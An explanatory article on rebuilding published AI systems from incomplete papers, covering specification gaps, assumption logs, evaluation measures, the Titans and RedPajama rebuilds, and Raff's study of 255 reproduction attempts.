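# Rebuilding published AI systems from incomplete descriptions, and what a failed rebuild shows

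## What it means to rebuild a published system

Rebuilding a published AI system means writing its program again from its authors' papers, without using their code. Researchers do this to check a result, or to use or extend a method whose authors never released a working version. The need is common because many papers come without code. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, but 27% of the 2024 papers still had public data and no code. The study counted any link to code in the text, even a broken one. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied a partly different set of five conferences and put code availability between 40% and 50%, depending on the conference,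 with a marked drop at all five in 2025.

In an invented example, a team wants to rebuild a system that finds chemical names in patents. The original authors described it in a workshop paper, a conference paper and a journal article, but released no code. Their system gives each candidate phrase two scores between 0 and 1, one for its spelling and one for the words around it. It combines the scores and keeps the phrase if the result passes a threshold, which does not appear in any of the three papers. The authors average the two scores in the text of the journal article but multiply them in the equation below it. The team follows the equation, tries a threshold of 0.6, and runs the program on the same test patents, which contain 500 chemical names. The rebuilt system finds 260 of them, while the original authors reported finding 420.

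A count of 260 has several possible explanations. The team may have a bug in its program, or may have chosen the wrong reading of the equation. The original authors may have left out a step or miscounted, or the method may never have worked as well as they reported.

*Reproducing Neural Ensemble Classifier for Semantic Relation Extraction in Scientific Papers* (Rim, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a rebuild of a system that had come first in three of the four subtasks of a 2018 competition. The task was to find and label relations between terms in scientific abstracts, such as one thing being part of another. The original team had not published its code or said which version of a text collection it had used to train part of the system, so Rim and colleagues downloaded several versions and kept the one whose word count was closest to the reported 90 million. On the most clearly described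 subtask, the rebuild scored 80.7 against a published 81.7. On the subtask of finding which terms are related at all, it scored 39.7 against 48.8. Rim and colleagues had met so many difficulties that they found it hard to say which had caused the shortfall.

### Rerun and rebuild

A rerun executes the original authors' code, usually on their data, while a rebuild uses new code written from the published description. If a rerun gives a different number from the published one, the cause may be the computer, the software versions, chance, or an error in the published figure. If a rebuild gives a different number, the cause may be any of these, or a problem in the description or the new code.

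*Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2018) describes how a researcher whose rebuild has failed can look for the cause. If she can get the original code, she can compare the two programs and learn whether she made a mistake, the original authors did, or neither did and a small difference between the programs changed the result. With only the article, she will often never find out. Benureau and Rougier add that she will then be inclined to report only her successes, so failed rebuilds are probably underreported.

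A rebuild can also reveal mistakes in the original code that a rerun would repeat. Hicsonmez and colleagues list some that a reader of the paper cannot see, such as training a system on the data later used to test it. Anyone who reruns that code will get the published number, but a rebuilder who follows the paper will get a lower, correct one.

Different bodies use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), defines a result as "reproduced" if another team obtains it with the original team's code and data, and as "replicated" if another team obtains it with materials it developed independently. The badges that ACM put on papers before May 2020 use the opposite definitions. Antunes and Hill (2024), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*, judge that most published work in computer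 science still follows ACM's old definitions, while Coakley and colleagues do not distinguish between the two words.

Specialists also use these terms inconsistently. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) reports that two successive speakers at a 2011 workshop on the subject gave opposite definitions. *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing*, by Cohen, Xia and colleagues, describes a journal editorial meant to settle the terms, whose writers decided before it was published that they had reversed two of them. "We could not reproduce the result" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote it and when. The text below uses "rerun" and "rebuild" in place of the original researchers' terms because these two words have no such history of conflicting use.

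### Gaps in the description

A specification gap is a place where the description leaves open a choice the implementer has to make. The three kinds below follow *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with slightly plainer names.

- An omission is a detail that is absent. The threshold in the chemical-name system is one.
- An ambiguity is a detail with several plausible readings. The authors of the relation-finding system gave 19 words as a maximum length, and Rim and colleagues could not be sure whether that included the words of the two terms themselves or only the words between them.
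- A contradiction is a detail stated in incompatible ways, like the average and the product in the journal article. A phrase with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has an average of 0.7 and a product of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.6 the system keeps the phrase on one reading and throws it away on the other.

Some conflicts appear only when the program runs. The relation-finding paper describes generating artificial training sentences and keeping the 61 that a language model scored above a stated cut-off. Rim and colleagues applied the same cut-off and were left with about 33,000. A different language model, or a different base for the logarithm in the score, could explain the difference, and neither would look like a problem to someone reading the paper. The team dropped the cut-off and kept the 61 highest-scoring sentences.

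That decision was an interpretation, a choice a rebuilder makes to close a gap. A careful team records every interpretation in an assumption log, along with the evidence for it and the alternatives considered. No log can cover everything, because rebuilders may not know the tacit details, which are things the original team did or knew but never wrote down, often because they seemed too obvious to mention.

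A paper can omit some details without leaving a gap in its method. Most current AI systems learn from examples through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to bring its outputs on those examples closer to the right answers. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose for this process, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the program handles between adjustments. Papers often omit these settings. Ma and colleagues count a missing rule for choosing a setting as a gap if the results depend on that setting, but they don't count an unreported batch size, since it is an ordinary setting and not part of the proposed idea. Their test is whether two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the method with no evidence of which one the authors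 intended.

The test is reasonable but hard to apply, because often nobody knows that a setting matters until someone changes it. The learning rate is among the most routine settings, yet when Rim and colleagues used the published rate of 0.01, training did not converge in their version, and they had to lower the rate to 0.005 for one type of network and 0.001 for the other.

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and take part of the method for a routine detail. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a description of a neural network leaves out a small operation that reshapes certain scores before the next step. The omission changes what the network computes, but a language model that they asked to check the description marked it as complete. Coakley and colleagues draw the line between method and routine detail differently. They list the experiment's setup, including hyperparameters,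 among seven items whose absence hinders a rebuild, though they add that not every paper needs all seven. The practical answer for a rebuilder is to log the routine settings too, and to decide which were in fact routine after seeing how much they change the system's score.

### How to read the score

Chance affects most of these scores. Programs use random numbers during training, for example to set the starting values or shuffle the examples, and a number called the random seed determines the sequence they get. The same program can therefore give a different result with a different seed. Benureau and Rougier show how misleading a single seed can be with a toy program that takes ten steps, each randomly up or down. With the seed 439, all ten steps go up. Researchers should therefore repeat an experiment with several seeds, though not all do.

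A system's score also needs a point of comparison. A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers compare with a new one. For the chemical-name system, it might be a program that looks up every word in a dictionary of chemicals. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and measures how much the system's performance drops. For example, removing the score for surrounding words would show how much that score contributed.

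For systems that find things, the two basic measures are recall and precision. Recall is the share of the items a system should find that it does find:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the items a system correctly found, and false negatives (FN) are the ones it missed. The rebuilt system found 260 names and missed 240, so its recall, TP/(TP + FN), is 260/500, or 0.52, compared with 0.84 for the original. The same formula applies to systems with memory, such as an assistant that stores facts about its user. Their false negatives are the facts they should have retrieved but didn't.

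Precision is the share of the items a system returns that are correct, or TP / (TP + FP), where FP (false positives) counts the wrong items. If the rebuilt system returned 300 phrases, its precision is 260/300, about 0.87. If the original returned 525, its precision was 0.80. So what the rebuild returns is slightly more accurate, but it misses far more. Many papers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low. Here F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.65, and anyone who saw only those two figures could not tell that the whole loss was in recall. For the subtask of finding related terms, Rim and colleagues give a precision of 30.2 and a recall of 58.0, on a scale of 100, but they compare these with only the published F1, so readers can't tell which of the two fell short of the original.

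### Four things that can fail

A negative result is a rebuild or rerun that does not reach the published result or does not show the claimed advantage. These are two of four kinds of failure. Cohen and colleagues similarly distinguish a paper's values, its findings (comparisons between values) and its conclusions.

Whether a rebuild has reproduced a published number depends on how close a result must be to count as a match, so a careful team sets a match target before it starts, specifying the result the rebuild must reach and the tolerance around it. Missing the number is weak evidence of a deeper problem, since even the original researchers can fail to reproduce their own results. Cohen and colleagues twice reported how often negation occurs in the same collection of texts, and the two figures differed by roughly a factor of two.

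A rebuild that misses the published score may still reproduce the claimed comparison, or it may fail to reproduce that too. Suppose the original paper reported that the dictionary program finds 210 of the 500 names, and the rebuilders' own dictionary program also finds 210. Their rebuilt system finds 260, so it still beats the dictionary program, but its lead has shrunk from 210 names to 50. The matching dictionary result also serves as a positive control, a known result that the rebuilt setup must reproduce before anyone takes its failures seriously. It suggests that the team has the right test data and counts correctly. Some researchers score the comparison separately. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) measures how far individual scores drift, then counts how many of the original pairwise rankings of systems still hold.

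A description fails when a competent reader cannot work out from it which system the authors built. It can fail even when the rebuilt system matches the published number, because the rebuilder may have guessed well. The descriptions in the chemical-name papers have failed in this sense, whatever the final count turns out to be.

Last, the method can fail, meaning that the idea, properly implemented, does not bring the advantage its authors claimed. Other researchers usually want to know this most, but a single low score is not nearly enough to establish it. The team with 260 names would first have to try the average in place of the product, along with other thresholds, and even then its system might differ from the original in a tacit detail.

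Researchers disagree about what a failed rebuild shows. Some hold that a competent reader should be able to rebuild the system from the paper alone, so a failure counts against the paper. Others regard the code and data as the real description and expect little from a rebuild that ignores them. A third group warns that the rebuilder may be at fault, because inexperience or bugs can make a sound method fail. Still others argue that a result that appears only when unstated details are exactly right is weak evidence about the method.

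## How researchers fill the gaps in a description

The team rebuilding the chemical-name finder has two known gaps to fill, the missing threshold and the choice between an average and a product. Real systems have many more. A careful team collects everything the authors published, lists the choices its own program will need, and looks for evidence on those the authors didn't specify. It decides only after this search, then logs each decision and tests the parts.

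Two published rebuilds show this work in detail. One is of Titans, a Google design for models that read very long inputs. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024) described the design in *Titans* but did not release their code. The other is of the training data for LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) released the models but not the data, and their paper, *LLaMA*, describes most of the seven data sources in about a paragraph each.

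### Collecting and dating the documents

The team starts with every paper, appendix, thesis, recorded talk and patent on the system. A thesis or appendix has room for settings that a short conference paper leaves out. A patent may describe the steps in more detail, but its writers want it to cover many variants, so it is weaker evidence of what the authors ran.

Rebuilders need to record the date of each document they use, because versions differ. The first version of the Titans paper is dated 31 December 2024, and in a footnote Behrouz and colleagues promised results from larger models in the next version. In the first version's abstract, they list genomics among the tasks and claim that Titans can handle inputs of more than 2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The abstract published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 includes neither genomics nor the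 2 million figure. A rebuilder who takes the method from one version and the result she wants to match from another may be trying to reproduce a result that the method never produced.

### Listing every choice

Omissions are hard to notice just by reading. They are easier to find by sketching the program and following one input through it, writing down the size of every intermediate result. Titans gives a good example.

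Most language models rely on attention, in which the model compares each token with the others in its input. The cost grows with the square of the input's length. Titans keeps attention for short stretches and adds a memory for the rest. The memory is a small neural network whose internal numbers, or weights, keep changing while the system reads. For each token x, the system computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the memory M has to learn to return v when given k. Its error is ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖². If the error would change steeply with a small change in the weights, the token counts as surprising. Behrouz and colleagues update the memory like this:

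S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

S is the accumulated surprise. η sets how much of the earlier surprise carries over, θ sets how strongly the new token counts, and α sets how much of the old memory the system discards.

In the variant called Memory as a Context (MAC), the system cuts the input into chunks. For each chunk it joins three things end to end: some fixed vectors learned in training (the "persistent memory"), whatever it retrieves from the memory, and the chunk itself. The memory returns one vector per token, so with a chunk of 32 tokens and 4 persistent vectors, the joined input has 4 + 32 + 32 = 68 positions. Attention returns 68 vectors and the remaining equations keep all of them, but the authors do not say how to get back to the chunk's 32. A programmer runs into this problem as soon as she connects this part to the next, even if she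 missed it through several readings of the equations.

The team then marks each item on its list as stated, vague, absent or contradictory. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about a different open dataset, contains an inventory of this kind for LLaMA. It goes through the processing steps one at a time, from the origin of the text to the removal of duplicates, and notes what Touvron and colleagues reported for each and what they did not. For example, they reported a tool for removing non-English web pages, but no additional language check for the code, books or scientific papers.

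### Looking for evidence

Researchers can fill some gaps by rereading the paper. A figure may contain a worked example. If the chemical-name paper had a figure showing a phrase with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and a combined score of 0.7, readers could conclude that the scores were averaged. Passing remarks help too. The Titans paper does not make clear whether the MAC block is a single layer or one of many in a stack. But Behrouz and colleagues mention using a certain connection "in all blocks", and they trained models of four sizes, from 170 million to 760 million weights. Both details suggest that the blocks are stacked.

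The earlier papers that a paper cites are often the best source for missing details, because authors tend to describe only what they changed. Behrouz and colleagues took their training procedure from an earlier paper on a design called Gated DeltaNet, and for forecasting they put their memory module inside an existing framework called Simba. A rebuilder should read those papers, and any code released with them, before guessing at what is missing.

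Published numbers can also give up more than their authors spelled out. Touvron and colleagues did not list the number of tokens in each LLaMA source, but they gave each source's share of training and the number of epochs, which is how many times the model went through it. For a run of 1.4 trillion tokens,

tokens in source = share × 1.4 trillion / epochs

The largest source, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, contains about 853 billion tokens (0.67 × 1.4 trillion / 1.10). A rebuilder can check the size of her own version against this figure before training.

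Released files can also serve as evidence. LLaMA came with a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur together, so its list of merges reflects the text it learned from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used LLaMA's list to estimate the makeup of that text. The estimate matched the stated languages, but its mix of web pages, code, books and other sources was very different from the published one. This is a reason to ask about the published mix, but it does not prove the mix wrong, because a team can build its tokenizer from a different sample than the one it trains the model on.

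The team should write to the authors after this reading, when it can ask short, specific questions. "Did you average the two scores or multiply them?" is much easier to answer than a request for help. An answer copied from an old settings file is more reliable than one from memory, so the log should record the source of each answer. Whether author replies make rebuilds succeed more often is a separate question.

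### Settling contradictions

No kind of statement is always right. Equations are more exact than prose, but a slip in one is easier to overlook. Sometimes only one reading makes sense. In their background section, Behrouz and colleagues label a function f as the "write" operation in an equation, then call it the "read" function in the next sentence. Since f takes the old memory and a new input and produces a new memory, it must be the write operation. In the chemical-name paper, the average and the product both make sense, so the team rebuilding the system needs outside evidence or has to try both.

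When an early paper conflicts with a later one, it is safer to follow the one that reports the number being matched, unless the authors explicitly correct it elsewhere. The later paper may correct a mistake, but it may also describe a system that has changed. If the 420 chemical names come from the journal article, the team should build the system described in that article.

A table of results usually deserves more weight than a remark in the text, because someone had to run experiments to produce it. Behrouz and colleagues write that a small extra operation, a convolution, does not significantly affect performance. In their ablation, removing it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 27.0 to 28.7, and lowered accuracy on long inputs from 92.7% to 90.3%. A rebuilder who believed the remark might leave the convolution out and lose more than two points of accuracy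 on long inputs.

A team can resolve other conflicts by working out what each number measures. Touvron and colleagues write that their entire dataset contains roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, but applying the formula above to all seven sources gives a total of about 1.26 trillion. The likely explanation is that 1.4 trillion includes repeats, since the model was trained on Wikipedia and the books more than twice. A team that missed this would collect about 140 billion tokens too many.

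### Choosing, logging and testing

If the evidence doesn't settle a detail, the team can adopt a default or test several options. A sensible default is the choice made in the earlier work the paper cites, or common practice at the time if that work doesn't cover it. Testing makes sense when the choice could affect the results and a run takes little compute.

But if the chemical-name team tries ten thresholds on the 500 test names and keeps the one that finds the number of names closest to 420, it has fitted its system to the published result, and the match is weak evidence about the description. The team should choose the threshold using separate data or by matching a number from an earlier stage, as Rim and colleagues did when they picked a text collection by its word count. It should also report every option it tried, including those that did badly.

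The assumption log is where all this ends up. An entry for the chemical-name system might read:

- Gap: how to combine the two scores.
- Kind: contradiction (average in the text, product in the equation).
- Evidence: nothing in the two earlier papers; authors have not replied.
- Choice: product.
- Alternative: average. Run it if the product misses the match target.
- Effect on recall: not yet measured.

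The team should record its choices as it makes them. After a few weeks, a choice someone made in five minutes starts to look like part of the method, and people forget there was an alternative.

Researchers test the components before the whole system, because a low final score doesn't show which part is at fault. For Titans, they can take some simple tests from the equations. With α set to 1, the old contents of the memory should vanish. With α set to 0 and no surprise, the memory should not change at all. They can then check that the memory learns a handful of key-value pairs on its own, and that a baseline reaches its published score on the same data. Finding a fault at any of these stages takes much less work than finding one in the finished system.

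### The Titans rebuild

Ten months after the first Titans paper, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, published a small rebuild with their choices made explicit. They found it unclear

- whether the system should make its predictions from the last chunk only or from all of them,
- whether the output should keep every position or shrink back to the size of the chunk,
- whether the MAC block is a shallow encoder or a layer that can be stacked,
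- and how the attention part was set up, including the number of heads (parallel attention operations), the number of layers and the way the system encodes word order.

They also complain that the original authors never isolated the effect of updating the memory while the system is in use, but a rebuilder can write the program without that experiment.

Di Nepi and colleagues say they implemented several plausible options for each ambiguity and compared them. This is the right approach, but they published no results for those comparisons, so readers can't see how much each choice mattered. The published experiments instead remove components and vary the input and chunk lengths.

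They tested the rebuild on filling in hidden words in news articles, predicting the next film a user will watch, and forecasting temperature readings from electrical transformers. The forecasting test used the memory alone, without attention. They compared the rebuild with a model similar to BERT (a language model that also learns by filling in hidden words), the recommendation system BERT4Rec, and the forecasting system iTransformer.

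| Task and measure | Rebuilt Titans | Attention only | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words, F1 | 0.0431 | 0.0400 | 0.0420 |
| Hidden words, accuracy | 0.0551 | 0.0539 | 0.0558 |
| Next film, right film in top five | 0.1434 | 0.1404 | 0.1758 |
| Next film, mean reciprocal rank | 0.4371 | 0.3418 | 0.4451 |
| Forecasting, mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.4872 | not tested | 0.4925 |

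Di Nepi and colleagues conclude that Titans does not always beat the baselines, mainly because chunking loses information, but that the memory consistently helps. Their results support the first conclusion better than the one about memory. All the models predict hidden words correctly only about one time in eighteen, and on this task the rebuild is slightly ahead on F1 and slightly behind on accuracy. The paper gives one figure per setup and no spread over random seeds, so chance could easily explain differences this small.

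The memory improves mean reciprocal rank the most. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right film in the system's list, but the reported figures cannot follow from that usual definition. BERT4Rec put the right film first in 6% of cases, in the top five in 18% and in the top ten in 26%. Even with the best positions those percentages allow, the average would be about 0.20, but the table lists 0.4451 for it. Di Nepi and colleagues may have averaged only over the cases where the film reached the top ten, which would make such a figure possible. They do not give their formula, although they wrote the paper to close specification gaps. On the simpler top-five measure, the memory adds only 0.003.

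The forecasting test is the most direct comparison because the original authors used the same dataset. They reported an error of 0.420 for their memory and 0.454 for iTransformer. In the rebuild, both did worse, at 0.487 and 0.493, and the memory's lead shrank from about 7% to about 1%. iTransformer, the positive control, also missed its published figure, so something in the data preparation, training or scoring probably differed for both systems. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the memory's shortfall to their lightweight implementation and sensitivity to hyperparameters. They do not mention another possible cause, the Simba framework, which the original authors built their forecaster around.

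The researchers also tested learning during use by freezing everything except the memory, which kept updating on news articles. After 50 passes, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and later they slowly got worse. That is a poor result for a memory that is supposed to learn during use. But the central claim about Titans is that the memory retains earlier parts of one long input, which is different from improving on news articles in general.

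The rebuild does not test that central claim. Limited hardware kept its inputs to 128 to 512 tokens, typically in chunks of 32 to 128. Behrouz and colleagues trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens and then looked for single facts hidden in texts of up to 16,000. In one of these tests, at the full length, MAC found the fact 95% of the time and three competing designs never did. A long-term memory is of little use to a model that reads 512 tokens, so a small benefit at that length is almost no evidence of the benefit at 16,000. The rebuild cannot show that the original results were wrong or that the gaps in the description caused the shortfall in forecasting.

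Later work on Titans can help with the remaining gaps. Di Nepi and colleagues found that larger chunks gave better scores. *TNT* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster training method that finishes by adapting the memory to smaller chunks to improve accuracy. These findings may be compatible, because "chunk" has two meanings in the original paper. It can mean the stretch of text that attention sees at once, or the group of tokens that the memory processes together in one batch of updates. Larger is plausibly better for the first and smaller for the second, in which case a rebuilder who used a single setting for both could not choose the better size for each.

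Comparing one's reading with someone else's can also reveal mistakes. Di Nepi and colleagues describe another variant, Memory as a Layer, as adding the memory "after the logits", meaning after the model's final scores. *Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts Titans to learning from recorded decisions, describes it as a memory layer followed by attention, which matches the original equations. The mistake probably did no harm, since Di Nepi and colleagues mainly built MAC, but it shows that rebuilders can get even a stated detail wrong.

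### The LLaMA data rebuild

RedPajama was an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training data and release it openly. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, list the uncertainties they met and the decision they took on each, which makes their list one of the clearer published assumption logs. It has no columns for evidence or rejected alternatives, however. Set beside the original description, the main entries look like this:

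| Item | What Touvron and colleagues reported | What Weber and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive snapshots | Five, from 2017 to 2020 | Five, one a year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Web quality filter | A classifier that recognises pages cited in Wikipedia | Their own classifier, trained on 300,000 pages, with a cut-off of 0.25 |
| Code quality filter | Rules on line length and share of letters and digits | Several exact limits, such as no line over 1,000 characters |
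| Wikipedia copy | June to August 2022 | 20 March 2023 |
| Duplicate books | Remove books with over 90% overlap | Remove near-duplicates with a method called SimHash |

Several of these gaps were narrower than they appear in the log. Touvron and colleagues did not name the five snapshots, but they gave the years of the snapshots and the months of the Wikipedia copy. The rebuilders used recent material instead, and three of their five snapshots fall outside the stated years. That choice makes sense for people who want a useful dataset, but it makes the dataset less like the original.

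The RedPajama team set the cut-off for its web filter to match the amount of text in LLaMA's web data. Together, the company behind the project, published a comparison in April 2023 showing 878 billion tokens of web pages for RedPajama and 852 billion for LLaMA. The match for code was much worse, at 59 billion tokens against 100 billion, so the team's exact limits on code files were probably stricter than the original rules. Even a close match in quantity is weak evidence that the content is similar, since two filters can keep the same amount of text but different pages.

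To test the quality of the data, the team trained its own models on it. The 7-billion-weight model scored 0.431 on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, against 0.472 for the LLaMA model of the same size. Together's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) gives a slightly lower LLaMA score, 0.465. The new model fell behind only on tasks scored by comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers, and did about as well as LLaMA when it had to write out an answer.

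Weber and colleagues suggest two causes. First, their data probably differed from LLaMA's. Second, they trained on an older supercomputer whose chips did not support the number format that most teams now use for stable training. They therefore had to use another format, FP16, and a lower learning rate of 0.00012, compared with Touvron and colleagues' 0.0003.

According to Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023), the model also used the architecture of Pythia, an earlier open model, instead of LLaMA's. Together chose it to compare the RedPajama dataset with the one Pythia was trained on. The choice suited that comparison, but it added another possible cause for any difference between the model's results and LLaMA's. Weber and colleagues also write that their learning rate fell linearly, as in LLaMA, but Touvron and colleagues had used a cosine curve.

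OpenLM Research removed most of these differences in *OpenLLaMA* by training on the RedPajama data with LLaMA's published architecture and settings, so that only the data differed. The developers report performance comparable to LLaMA's on most tasks. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, their model scored 0.67 to LLaMA's 0.68, while Weber and colleagues had measured 0.64 for their own model and 0.70 for LLaMA. This suggests that much of the gap came from the training setup and less from the guesses about the data. The comparison is not conclusive, because the OpenLLaMA team used a different set of tests from HELM.

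*OpenLLaMA* also helps resolve a contradiction in the RedPajama paper. Weber and colleagues write that their model also did worse than LLaMA on a second set of tests, but in their table the two averages are practically equal, 0.6882 and 0.6881. LLaMA's score in the table on a set of easy science questions, only 0.525, looks odd. OpenLM Research tested LLaMA on the same questions and got 0.68 for plain accuracy and 0.52 for accuracy adjusted for answer length. The table's column is for plain accuracy, so the adjusted figure was probably entered by mistake. With 0.68 in its place, LLaMA's average rises to about 0.707, which agrees with the text, although a table is usually more reliable than the text.

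### How the choices multiply

Even a few gaps leave many possible systems. If a description has five gaps with three plausible options each, 3⁵ = 243 different systems fit it. If a rebuilder has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the authors on each gap, and the five choices are independent, her chance of matching all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She would therefore build a different system about two times out of three. The 80% is an illustrative figure, not a measured rate of agreement between rebuilders and authors.

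A team's choices on the five gaps are probably not independent. A team that finds the authors' earlier code may fill all five gaps correctly, while a team that misunderstands the purpose of the design will probably get several wrong together. Some choices also constrain others. If the Titans block is one of a stack, its output has to suit the next block, which narrows the options for the output's size. If the chance of matching each gap is 80% and we assume nothing about how the gaps are related, the chance of matching all five could be anything from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the teams that miss one gap miss them all, and zero if every team misses exactly one.

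Many mismatches are also harmless. A copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 has mostly the same articles as one from the summer before. If only two of the five gaps noticeably affect the score, the chance of getting both right is 0.8², or 64%, again assuming independence. But the team doesn't know in advance which two matter.

Testing all 243 systems is rarely possible. The 7-billion-weight RedPajama model needed 3,072 processors. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs, one for the starting system and two for each gap, but it misses cases where two choices matter only in combination. A team that can't do even 11 runs can use its log to find the entries with the weakest evidence and the largest likely effect, and test alternatives to those first.

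## The view that a paper should be enough to rebuild the system

A team that has to choose among 243 possible systems may reasonably ask why the paper left so many options open. Some researchers blame the paper. In their view, a paper should describe what produces the result well enough for other people to produce it too. If a competent reader follows the paper and gets a different result, the description is inadequate, even if the original program works as reported.

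The best argument for this view is that a published score is supposed to be evidence for an idea, as well as a record of what one program did. The chemical-name finder paper reports that its program found 420 names, and it also claims that combining a spelling score with a context score finds 84% of the names. Other researchers want to use that idea in other programs. If only the original program ever finds 420, something other than the described idea may be producing the result, and the authors may not know what it is.

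Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, calls a successful rebuild without the authors' code "independent reproducibility" and argues that a paper is scientifically sound and complete only if it makes such a rebuild possible. A failed rebuild may mean that the authors explained the method badly, left out a small but important detail, or described something other than what they programmed.

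Rerunning a paper's code cannot reveal a mismatch between the code and the paper, because it repeats whatever the code does, including its mistakes. If the code fixes a random seed that happened to give a high score, every rerun gives the same score. Shared code can also carry a mistake into every new system built on it.

### Why a different experiment can be better evidence

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, goes further and argues that exact repetition is hardly worth doing. Drummond uses "replicability" to mean repeating an experiment without changes, and "reproducibility" to mean getting the same result from an experiment that differs from the original.

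The main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, a moon of Jupiter, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he proposed that light took time to cross the changing distance. Many astronomers preferred explanations involving Jupiter's orbit and its moons. More than fifty years later, James Bradley convinced most astronomers when he found a shift in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light could explain. Watching Io again with the same telescope would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

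Drummond concludes that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the stronger the support it can give. An exact repeat gives the least support and mainly guards against fraud, which Drummond considers too rare to justify the work of preparing and reviewing every file behind a paper.

The argument works well when a rebuild succeeds. Bradley's result was convincing because his method had so little in common with Rømer's. But when a rebuild fails, such differences make the failure hard to interpret, because any of them could have caused it.

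Drummond also only partly agrees with people who want complete papers. On this account, researchers doing a good reproduction deliberately leave out the original's irrelevant details, so a paper needs to contain only what matters to the result. That standard is sensible, but authors can meet it only if they know what matters.

### Raff's 255 attempts

Raff tested how often papers meet the standard by trying to rebuild the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He made his first attempts between 2012 and 2017. He excluded papers if he had seen their released code before succeeding, or if he knew the authors well.

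He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For speed-ups, he accepted the right order of magnitude, so a speed-up of 300 times could match a claimed 700. For comparisons between methods, he wanted at least 90% of the new method's rankings to agree with the published ones. In his worked example of this rule, he multiplies 95% by 90% and gets 81%, but the correct answer is 85.5%. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the original, and he judged some results, such as the quality of generated images, by eye.

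By these criteria he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. He then recorded 26 features of each paper and its circumstances and found that ten had a statistically significant relationship with success. His counts give these rates for six of them:

| Feature | Rebuilt | Attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed one reading | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Needed two or three readings | 70 | 78 | 90% |
| Needed four or five readings | 33 | 57 | 58% |
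| Needed six or more readings | 14 | 75 | 19% |
| Hyperparameters specified | 138 | 192 | 72% |
| Hyperparameters not specified | 21 | 55 | 38% |
| Mainly empirical paper | 66 | 80 | 83% |
| Mix of theory and practice | 65 | 91 | 71% |
| Mainly theoretical paper | 31 | 84 | 37% |
| Program of up to 500 lines | 82 | 103 | 80% |
| Program of 500 to 1,500 lines | 50 | 88 | 57% |
| Program of over 1,500 lines | 30 | 64 | 47% |
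| No pseudocode | 58 | 79 | 73% |
| Pseudocode as terse steps | 23 | 57 | 40% |
| Fuller pseudocode | 67 | 102 | 66% |
| Pseudocode close to real code | 14 | 17 | 82% |
| Needed a computer cluster | 0 | 10 | 0% |

Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program. Surprisingly, papers with no pseudocode were reproduced more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff suggests that authors who omit pseudocode explain the method well in some other way, while terse steps make readers go back and forth through the paper.

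Papers with more tables per page were rebuilt successfully more often, and those with more equations per page less often. Tables may help because they give the rebuilder exact numbers to aim for. Both relationships are among the weaker ones, though, and with 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would pass by chance. Success also varied by topic. Raff rebuilt 27 of 28 deep-learning papers and none of the six on Bayesian methods, but he warns that he is not an expert in every field he tried.

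Neither the year of publication nor the release of code made a significant difference to whether Raff could rebuild a paper's system. He succeeded with 92 of the 136 papers that had released code, which he had not looked at, and with 70 of the 119 that had not.

Authors' replies mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply, and with one of the 24 for which he didn't. He often wrote to ask about things that were unclear or missing, so these papers were probably harder than average. His success rate for all 50 was 46%, compared with 68% for the other 205.

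The simplest explanation is that the replies contained what the papers lacked. Another, which Raff mentions, is that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Authors who answer email may also write more careful papers. Whatever the cause, a rebuild that needed the authors' help does not show that the paper was enough. Without the 22 successes that followed a reply, he rebuilt 140 of 255, or 55%. That is a better measure of how often the paper was enough than 63.5%, although he might have managed some of the 22 alone.

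Raff did not record why each failed attempt failed. Looking back, he remembered four main reasons:

- unclear notation or language
- a missing step
- a missing hyperparameter or a "minor" detail that made a big difference
- equations whose gradients (the slopes that training follows) he had to derive himself, with results that did not match

The first three are specification gaps. The gradients are different because they can be derived from the equations. A rebuilder who derives them wrongly may have had a complete description that was hard to use. Raff adds that he rarely suspected a paper's results were false, so his 93 failures don't imply 93 bad results.

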